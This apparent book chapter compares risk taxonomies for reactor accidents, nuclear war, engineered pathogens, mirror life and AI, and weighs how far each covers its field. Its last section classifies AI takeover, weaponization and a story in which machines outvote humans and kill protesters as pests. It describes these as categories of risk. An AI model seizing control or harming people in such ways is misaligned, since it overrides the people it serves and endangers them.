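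### The accident that regulators prepared for

Before the study, regulators judged plants without calculating probabilities. They chose a set of "credible" accidents, originally called maximum credible accidents, and required each design to cope with them. They focused mostly on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. This looks reasonable, because a plant that can survive the biggest break should also survive a smaller one.

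Preparing a reactor for the largest pipe break doesn't prepare it for a small one, because the two accidents need different pumps. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor drops sharply, and low-pressure pumps can add large amounts of water. When a small pipe breaks, water leaks out while the pressure stays high, so only pumps that work against high pressure can replace it.

Rasmussen's team found that large breaks mattered less than people had thought, and that small breaks, transients and human error mattered more. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the research nor the regulatory staff had adequately adjusted their priorities. The complaint was fair, though regulators had not ignored the study entirely. At one of the two plants the team analysed, the largest contributor to meltdown risk was a problem with check valves, and engineers had already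 dealt with it at the reactors that had it. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had called the study unreliable.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, which amounted to a small loss-of-coolant accident. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off. High-pressure pumps came on automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water level fell below the top of the fuel, and engineers later found that about half the core had melted. The President's Commission on the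 Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that leaving the pumps alone would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck.

The best evidence that the attention to large breaks was partly to blame concerns hydrogen, which forms when very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. When regulators licensed the plant, they accepted the owner's view that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion inside the containment building formed in less than ten hours. The commission also found that regulators had paid too little attention to leaks the size of the one at Three Mile Island.

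The operators' mistakes had other causes, including deficient training, confusing instruments and warnings that nobody passed on. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote that the same event at full power might well have damaged the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility also saw the problem, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned plant operators. A regulator that took small breaks more seriously might have warned them, but this can't be proved from the record.

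People have disagreed about whether the study predicted the accident. Thomas Pigford, a member of the president's commission, wrote in a *Supplemental View* that engineers had known of, analysed and predicted an accident of this type. Bartel is more reserved. The study identified small breaks as a pathway to core damage, but it did not include the scenario in which operators misread their instruments and turned off the pumps they needed. It also examined a plant with a different design.

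The president's commission went further and wrote that, by the study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected in the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That can't be true of a meltdown, because at one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years is 2%. The statement makes sense if it refers to the leak, which by the study's estimates was far more likely than the damage.

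The accident still restored the study's reputation. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that investigators called for more risk assessment, and that engineers who no longer had to prove reactors were safe could use the method to find weaknesses.

### Counting meltdowns after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, emergency power ran the cooling systems until a tsunami disabled it, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres, but the tsunami was about 14 metres high.

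This pathway was also already known. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a meltdown, and US regulators had issued a rule about it in 1988. Lewis and colleagues had included tsunamis in a list of eight events that could disable several safety systems at once. The Japanese plant's owners knew that tsunamis happen, but they prepared for too small a wave, and listing tsunamis as a hazard doesn't establish how large a wave to prepare for.

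By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, enough to compare the study's prediction with experience, though the result depends on what counts as one meltdown.

| What counts | Number by 2011 | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Reactors that melted (three of them at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 2,800 |
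| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,750 |
| US reactors since the 1970s study began (Three Mile Island) | 1 | About 1 in 3,500 |

All these rates are several times higher than 1 in 20,000. The American figure is weak evidence against the study, since the chance of at least one accident in 3,500 reactor-years would be 16% if the study's rate were right. The worldwide figure is harder to dismiss. At the study's rate, 0.7 meltdowns would be expected in 14,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 3%.

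In the study's defence, it analysed two American plants, and its team warned against applying the results to reactors of other designs. Chernobyl's reactor was very different and had no proper containment building. The team's stated range went as high as 1 in 4,000. Three accidents in 14,000 reactor-years is a rate just inside that range, but counting the five melted reactors instead puts the rate above it.

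Both counts are reasonable, depending on the question. Someone who lives beside a reactor wants to know how often a reactor melts down and should count the three at Fukushima separately, while someone who wants to know how often the world will have a nuclear disaster should count the tsunami once. The study's figure was a rate per reactor, which favours counting five meltdowns, but its trees treated each reactor in isolation. Reactors have run for more than 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without a meltdown, which brings the rate to about one melted reactor per 4,100 reactor-years.

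Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, was much kinder about the study in 2015. Bartel quotes him as saying that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Bartel also writes that the study covered only accidents that began inside a plant running at full power, which is slightly too strong, because Rasmussen's team considered earthquakes, floods and tornadoes before setting them aside. This limit qualifies Budnitz's praise. The study's list of accidents has held up well for broken pipes and failed pumps, but the two most instructive events since the draft, a fire and a tsunami, were of kinds the team thought it could neglect.

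### Sorting the paths to nuclear war

Rasmussen's team could leave out sabotage because most reactor accidents start unintentionally. Analysts of nuclear war have to account for human decisions, so they usually sort the paths to it by what the people involved intended.

In a *deliberate* war, a government decides to strike first. An *inadvertent* war grows out of a crisis or conventional war that neither side meant to turn nuclear. An *accidental* war starts with a technical fault, such as a false warning of attack. In an *unauthorised* launch, someone with access to a weapon uses it without permission. A *third party*, such as a terrorist group or another country, could also provoke a war between two nuclear powers. Writers define these categories differently, and some call a launch after a false alarm inadvertent.

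Actual events can also fit more than one of the listed paths. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. If Soviet leaders had believed the warning and fired, a technical fault would have caused the war, but the order would have been deliberate and nobody would have wanted the outcome. Relations between the two countries were also very tense that month, which would have made the warning easier to believe.

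Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) dealt with this by describing combinations of causes. Their *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* contains 14 interrelated scenarios. These differ in whether a state means to strike first, whether a crisis or conventional war comes beforehand, whether leaders intend to escalate, and whether a false alarm or a nuclear explosion outside war, such as a terrorist bomb, plays a part. They suggested that the scenarios cover perhaps all the ways nuclear war could begin. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, as a first step towards estimating the probabilities, but did not estimate an overall probability.

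A made-up example shows why combinations matter. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch in normal times and a 1 in 50 chance during a crisis. If the world is in crisis 5% of the time, the yearly chance of war from a false alarm is 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02), or about 1 in 5,100. Slightly more than half of that risk comes from false alarms during crises. An analyst who filed false alarms under "accidental" and crises under "inadvertent", and estimated each separately, could miss this combined risk.

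Finding numbers that aren't made up is harder. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review by a committee that advises the US government, starts from Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and adds a fourth, about the period in which the events might happen. It notes that the only direct evidence from war is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those attacks are weak evidence about a war between two nuclear powers, because Japan had no nuclear weapons.

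The 81 years since then without a nuclear attack are also weak evidence. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 44%. At 0.1%, it would be 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate.

Near misses, such as the 60 incidents, offer more data, but it isn't obvious how close they came to disaster. Lewis and colleagues had discussed this problem after Browns Ferry. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of you is a near miss, because meteorites land by chance. Hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street every day, but these aren't near misses, because the drivers are steering. A false alarm could be like either. If other officials would have checked Petrov's report against radar and waited, the world was in less danger than the story suggests, but if they would have passed it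 up the chain as fact, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. The National Academies committee adds that governments may have fixed the fault behind an old incident, or may only think they have.

Counting is difficult for radiological attacks, as it was for Fukushima. The committee found 13 in the Global Terrorism Database, but one person in Japan carried out ten of them by mailing envelopes of radioactive minerals to government offices over three days.

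War games can suggest paths that the records don't contain. Players act as governments in a crisis and face the results of their decisions. But the committee points out that each game typically follows only the scenario its players' choices produce, and that other players might have chosen differently. A game in which nobody uses nuclear weapons shows one way a crisis could end peacefully, but not how likely the next crisis is to do so.

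### The bomb that could not burn the sky

The history of nuclear weapons also includes an unusually clear case of experts ruling out one catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

In a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that spreads through the air. Such a reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the maximum possible. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures,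 where the losses were 1.6 times the gains. They called for more work because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental data.

The argument is strong because it doesn't rely on a list of scenarios. Whoever drops the bomb and wherever it lands, igniting the atmosphere would require the same physical step, and the calculation rules out that step. Fallout doesn't depend on that step, so the calculation doesn't rule it out. A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with radioactive debris and drifts downwind. In 1954 the American test called Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The atmosphere did not ignite, but the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing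 boat, and one of the crew died.

Physicists took decades longer to notice another danger in the atmosphere. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke. The following year Turco, Toon and colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause severe cooling over whole continents. They called this nuclear winter, and it could starve people even in countries that were not bombed.

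Nuclear winter itself depends on several steps. Cities have to burn fiercely, and the soot has to rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and stay there long enough to ruin harvests. Critics have disputed individual steps. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better climate model to argue that the cooling would be closer to a nuclear autumn. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to have much effect on the climate. Researchers who expect a severe winter reply that the simulated city contained too little to burn.

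In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that, if the soot does rise, famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In 2025 a team led by Yuning Shi at Pennsylvania State University modelled production of maize, the world's most widely grown grain. It fell by 7% with about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 165 million.

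The National Academies returned to the subject in 2025 with *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which traced the effects from explosions through fires and smoke to climate, crops and society. It found large uncertainties, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027.

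If the Los Alamos researchers are right about the soot, a regional war would not cause most of the predicted famine deaths. It would still cause explosions, burns and fallout, and importing countries would still lose the shipments of fuel, fertiliser and grain they depend on.

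## Engineered pathogens: lists of agents, experiments and actors

Specialists in dangerous pathogens often start by sorting outbreaks by origin into natural, accidental and deliberate ones. They have to study all three, whereas reactor analysts mostly study accidents and analysts of nuclear war mostly study decisions.

Anthrax outbreaks have been natural, accidental and deliberate. People have long caught it from infected livestock. In 1979 it escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 2001 somebody mailed it to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Vaccinating cattle would not have prevented the last two outbreaks, and better air filters at the plant would have helped only in Sverdlovsk.

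The three origins seem to cover every case, and some cases have more than one. The Soviet Union made the Sverdlovsk anthrax as a weapon and released it by mistake. An outbreak's origin can also take a long time to establish. In 1984 salmonella made 751 people ill in The Dalles, Oregon, and health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later it emerged that followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated salad bars to test a plan for keeping voters at home in a county election. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory.

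The three categories never need updating, though officials may have to move a case from one to another. But a laboratory needs something more specific to know which microbes to lock up or which experiments to avoid.

### Named agents

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the agents that could most threaten the public and to control their transfer. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. The resulting select agent list includes about 60 viruses, bacteria and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register and guard them, and the FBI runs background checks on the staff.

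A laboratory can check in a minute whether its microbe is on the list, but the list contains only what somebody has already thought to name. Officials must review it at least every two years, but additions tend to follow events. The SARS virus killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003 but was not added until 2012. Officials added the 1918 flu virus in October 2005, the month scientists announced they had rebuilt it.

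The list also does little to control what people do with an agent they hold legally. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. The virus was already on the American list, so the Wisconsin laboratory had to keep it secure, but the listing didn't settle whether anybody should do the experiment.

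### Types of experiment

Ten years earlier, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues had reported an altered mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so it was unlikely to appear on a list of human threats, but the result raised concern that smallpox could be altered in a similar way. A committee of the US National Research Council discussed the case in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its chair, Gerald Fink. The committee named seven types of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out or publishes them.

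The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories remain in current rules. ("GOF" stands for gain of function, which means giving an organism a new or stronger ability.) Those rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also have seven categories.

| Fink report, 2004: experiments that would | US policy, July 2026: outcomes |
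|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Make a pathogen resist useful drugs | Resistance to useful treatments, or escape from detection |
| Help a pathogen escape detection | Same category as drug resistance |
| Make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
| Make a pathogen spread more easily | Increasing stability or spread |
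| Change which species a pathogen infects | Changing which hosts or tissues an agent infects |
| Help turn an agent into a weapon | No category of its own |
| Not listed | Making a population more susceptible |
| Not listed | Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent |

A list of experiments can catch dangerous work on a microbe that is on no agent list, but it works badly when the danger is unexpected. The Australian team was trying to make mice infertile, and a reviewer who read its plan might well have approved it. The Fink committee also limited its list to microbes and to dangers it thought plausible, and expected that others would have to widen it. The committee proposed a permanent national board to advise on such research, and the government set one up soon afterwards.

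### Actors and capabilities

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies report for the US Defense Department, rated about a dozen things an attacker might do with modern biology. The ratings were based on how usable the technology was, how well the product would work as a weapon, what expertise and resources the attacker would need, and how well society could detect and respond to an attack.

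The framework sorts dangers by what people can do, so it doesn't depend on naming agents. But it covers only deliberate attacks, not accidents, and its ratings reflect conditions at the time they were made. The committee rated the creation of entirely new pathogens a relatively low concern, mainly because it was so hard. It also named the technical bottlenecks that kept each rating down, so that later analysts could raise a rating when a bottleneck disappeared. This gives the framework a better plan for updating than the select agent list has, provided that somebody keeps watching the bottlenecks.

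An easier way to classify actors is to name them. The July 2026 policy bans federal money for life sciences research that involves "entities of concern", meaning certain countries and, abroad, certain institutions and individuals. Officials are to review the list every year. Such a list would not have helped prevent the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

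### Adversaries who change their plans

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which compared the risks from 28 agents. It used event trees, as Rasmussen's team had done for reactors. The early branches covered the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and what to attack, and later branches covered whether the attack worked and how quickly doctors responded. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices much as they might estimate the probability that a valve would fail.

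Two years later a National Research Council committee criticised this in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). Unlike a valve or a pump, a terrorist can respond to defences, for example by learning about a new vaccine and picking a different agent. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probabilities of terrorists' choices from a model of what they want and know, instead of using fixed numbers as inputs. It recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults.

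A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack each year. Terrorists choose agent A 80% of the time, which would kill 1,000 people, and agent B 20% of the time, which would kill 900. The expected toll is

0.1 × (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 900) = 98 deaths a year.

If the government stockpiles a treatment that cuts deaths from A to 100 and the terrorists' choices stay the same, the expected toll falls to 0.1 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900), or 26. If they hear about the stockpile and always choose B, it falls only to 0.1 × 900, or 90. The stockpile then prevents 8 deaths a year, and assuming fixed probabilities overstates its benefit ninefold, at 72.

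Real attackers sometimes switch weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and a lot of money, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

However, attackers don't always switch, because they may lack the skill to use B or not know about the stockpile. They might also give up, in which case the stockpile would save more lives than the fixed probabilities imply. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended event trees as one useful tool among several, arguing that an attacker's choice is uncertain to the defender and so can have a probability. That is right, but the probability has to change when the defences do. In the example, the stockpile saves between 8 and 72 lives a year if the terrorists still attack, and narrowing that range requires considering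 how they would respond to the stockpile.

### Disease X

All these lists identify what they cover, even if only as a type of experiment. In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for epidemic research, as a placeholder for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. The other seven entries were known diseases or groups of them, including Ebola, Zika and Lassa fever.

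Disease X is an official version of the "other" category. Such categories usually don't help people prepare, but Disease X proved somewhat more useful because some preparations don't depend on the pathogen. For example, researchers can agree in advance on how to run a drug trial during an epidemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund for vaccine research, paid for methods of making vaccines that scientists could adapt quickly to a new disease.

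COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. The virologist Marion Koopmans wrote in February 2020 that it fitted the Disease X category. It also fitted the 2018 list's joint entry for SARS and MERS reasonably well, since the new virus was closely related to the one that causes SARS. Work on a vaccine for MERS, a related disease, helped scientists design COVID-19 vaccines within weeks.

In July 2024 the WHO based its priorities on how pathogens are related. More than 200 scientists had assessed 1,652 pathogens, grouped into 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. The resulting report, *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024), recommends research on whole families and picks "prototype" pathogens to study in depth, so that the knowledge will carry over to their relatives. This would make an unknown virus from a well-studied family much less surprising, but it wouldn't do the same for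 a pathogen with no natural relatives. Only a placeholder entry like Disease X covers such a pathogen.

### From lists to outcomes in US policy

American research rules have also moved away from naming agents. In 2012 the government began to require review of experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and were likely to produce one of seven outcomes, which were almost the same as those in the 2026 policy. Because both conditions had to be met, like inputs joined by an AND in a fault tree, a dangerous experiment on an unlisted microbe did not require review.

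In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that widened the list of agents and added a second category, defined by how a pathogen would behave rather than by its name. This category covered pathogens likely to cause a pandemic, including ones that an experiment might create. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it.

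The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. In a notice relayed by the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend support elsewhere. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so fear of a pandemic is a weak reason to stop studying it.

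The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The U.S. Government describes it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent, listed or not, if that research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Because it includes research that "achieves" such an outcome, it covers unexpected results like the mousepox one, after which a researcher would have to stop at once and report within 24 hours.

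If an experiment only might produce a banned outcome, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. The select agent rules remain in force, so a laboratory now has to consider both the agents on the list and the outcomes of its experiments.

The new rule covers more dangers than the old one but is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a microbe is on a list, but people will disagree about whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". The researcher first judges this in writing, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the answers that report no danger. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the magazine behind the Huxiu article that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all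 research on infectious disease. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota infectious disease centre, reports a similar objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

The definitions also set a lower limit on probability. For research to "have the potential" for a banned outcome, experts must expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes anything "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Without such a limit, reviewers would have to examine nearly all of biology. But a thousand experiments a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, would together have about a 1% chance of causing one each year, even though each experiment would fall below the limit.

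The policy also has full force only for federally funded research, although officials are considering rules for private work. It does not cover research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The main safeguards for AI models that could help with such designs are therefore the developers' own capability thresholds.

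Agencies had to issue detailed guidance within 120 days, by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

Rules for companies that sell custom-made DNA have followed the same course. Under a 2024 framework, sellers compared each order with the genes of regulated agents. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, acknowledges that those agents "do not represent the entirety of the potential risks". From 13 October 2026, sellers were also due to check for any sequence known to help cause disease or make a toxin, whatever organism it came from. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

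On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a federal standards agency will maintain a list of worrying sequences and a method for recognising others, and will test the screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It binds only buyers with federal research money, so a seller whose customers have none has little reason to pay for screening.

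### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and one could not evolve from existing life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They concluded that these bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had started out sceptical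 that the danger was serious.

Their case rests on established biology and on experiments with mirror molecules, because the only direct test would be to make the organism. They have no calculation like the one about igniting the atmosphere that would confirm the danger or rule it out. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror organisms was at least a decade away, and two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years, so there is some time to find out more.

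None of the existing lists named mirror bacteria. The select agent list contains organisms that exist, or once did. The WHO's families group pathogens by natural descent, and a mirror bacterium would have no natural relatives. The Fink report's category for making a harmless microbe harmful could arguably have covered mirror bacteria, but it did not lead officials to the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, for work intended to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Adamala and colleagues note that others had written about the dangers before, though never thoroughly, so more searching might have found the hazard earlier.

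The response since then has been quick compared with the SARS virus's nine-year wait. Scientists have held open meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. A fund set up to support discussion of the subject asked the National Academies for a workshop, and their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) contains the proceedings.

In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied their own test for risky experiments on pathogens and concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms. Their opinion carries some weight because they have generally defended gain-of-function research, and Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* sharply criticises them for it. They reasoned that if an escape could be existential, "even the remotest possibility of that occurring must be taken seriously". The July 2026 policy excludes highly unlikely outcomes, so it does not apply that principle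 in general.

The policy does ban federal money for mirror organisms. A footnote places their creation under the first of the seven outcomes, enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent. Few readers would otherwise look for it there, since making a mirror bacterium from scratch doesn't enhance any existing agent. So although the policy was meant to replace lists with general outcomes, the government still had to name this hazard to be sure of covering it, and could do so only because someone had already warned about it. The government plans to review the policy at least every four years, which gives it a regular chance to add newly identified hazards.

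For mirror life, updating a list after an accident may be too late. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers before then, and to treat medicines and other defences only as a fallback. The report starts from the scientists' assessment, and one of its ten authors signed the 2024 warning, so it isn't independent evidence that the danger is real.

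Adamala and colleagues asked for limits on a few key steps towards mirror bacteria, but not for new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The American footnote doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or those funded by other governments. As of September 2026, according to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about a ban.

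## How AI risk taxonomies divide the field, and whether they cover it

Researchers and companies write most lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 74 documents that classify these risks, nearly all from after 2020. The same word often refers to different dangers. A "privacy" risk, for example, can be a chatbot that leaks personal details from its training data or a government that watches its citizens. The documents also divide the risks by different rules, and the choice of rule affects what a list can miss.

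### Dividing by intent

Critch and Russell (2023) aimed for an exhaustive taxonomy in *TASRA*. They used the logic of fault trees, asking five yes-or-no questions about the people who create an AI technology that harms society.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
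| Do the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they mainly working for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization (if yes, 6. State weaponization) |

Every harm falls into one of the six types because each question has only two possible answers. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case doesn't make a taxonomy useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be uninformative. They chose accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

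Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators expected or wanted, which makes sense only if the creators are one group. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though prices soon recovered. Type 1 covers cases like this, where nobody created the combination, and Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other types leave something out.

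The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear has no type of its own. If the developers believed their system was safe, the takeover would be "worse than expected". But the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, so a takeover by one of their systems could count as "willful indifference", even if the system behaved the same way. A terrorist attack planned with a company's chatbot could also count as willful indifference, because the taxonomy's questions are about the chatbot's creators, although "criminal weaponization" seems a better fit. Two disasters that need very different safeguards can therefore share a type.

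### Five categories of omnicide

Critch later wrote a second taxonomy, with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for people who ask how AI could cause extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It separates events that nobody intended from events that began with an intent to kill, and divides the intentional ones by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself had the intent. An event that fits several of the five categories goes into the first one it fits, so the probabilities of the five add up to the total probability of omnicide involving AI, unlike those of the 24 overlapping risks in the Delphi survey.

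Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive. The first division is clearly exhaustive, since either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. The second lists four kinds of actor, and someone could in principle add another. Their "individuals" are a relatively small group, so a leaderless movement of millions who want humanity to end would fit awkwardly. The claim is right if a category can be stretched to include such a movement.

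Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover only extinction by killing. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and Critch and Tsimerman apologise in case this is "a conceptual or moral failing". They reason that killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent. This is convincing for falling birth rates, because even if every generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to die out. But an engineered virus that made everyone infertile could spread in months, and the last people would die of old age a little over a century later. The categories leave out such an attack because it would kill nobody, even though it would be deliberate. They also leave out permanent disempowerment and a plague that kills a billion people.

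The "unintentional" category covers very different mechanisms. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots win legal rights and come to outnumber human voters, and most people starve because farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. A laboratory's accidental release of a lethal microbe designed by AI would belong in the same category, but limits on robots' voting rights would not contain the microbe. "Unintentional" is a catch-all, much like "all other problems" in the fault tree for the car, and people who see it beside four named culprits may underrate it for the same reason.

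It isn't always obvious whether a scenario counts as intentional. In the starvation story, machines kill some protesters "as pests", which looks like an intent to kill. Critch and Tsimerman also count an omnicide as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims. Their scheme would therefore classify a nuclear war that began with a false alarm as intentional, though analysts of nuclear war would usually call it accidental.

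### Is it necessary to prevent all five?

Critch and Tsimerman call it a tautology that "preventing all five pathways is logically necessary for human survival". This is nearly right, because any of the five would leave almost everyone dead. But survival requires only that none of them happens, which could be a matter of luck. Even if one did happen, a few survivors might rebuild.

The statement is also a tautology, so it can't show that a pathway is physically possible or that it deserves funding. It is just as true that humanity must avoid omnicide on prime-numbered days and on all other days, but nobody would fund a separate programme for each. Preventing all five would not be enough to ensure survival either, since people could still die out from too few births.

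Ana could accept the tautology and reply that all five pathways need a superintelligence, so her ban would close them all. Answering her requires showing how a disaster could happen without one. Critch and Tsimerman's story about states is more useful for this than their taxonomy. Its drones coordinate well and follow preset orders, but nothing in the plot requires them to be better than people at nearly everything.

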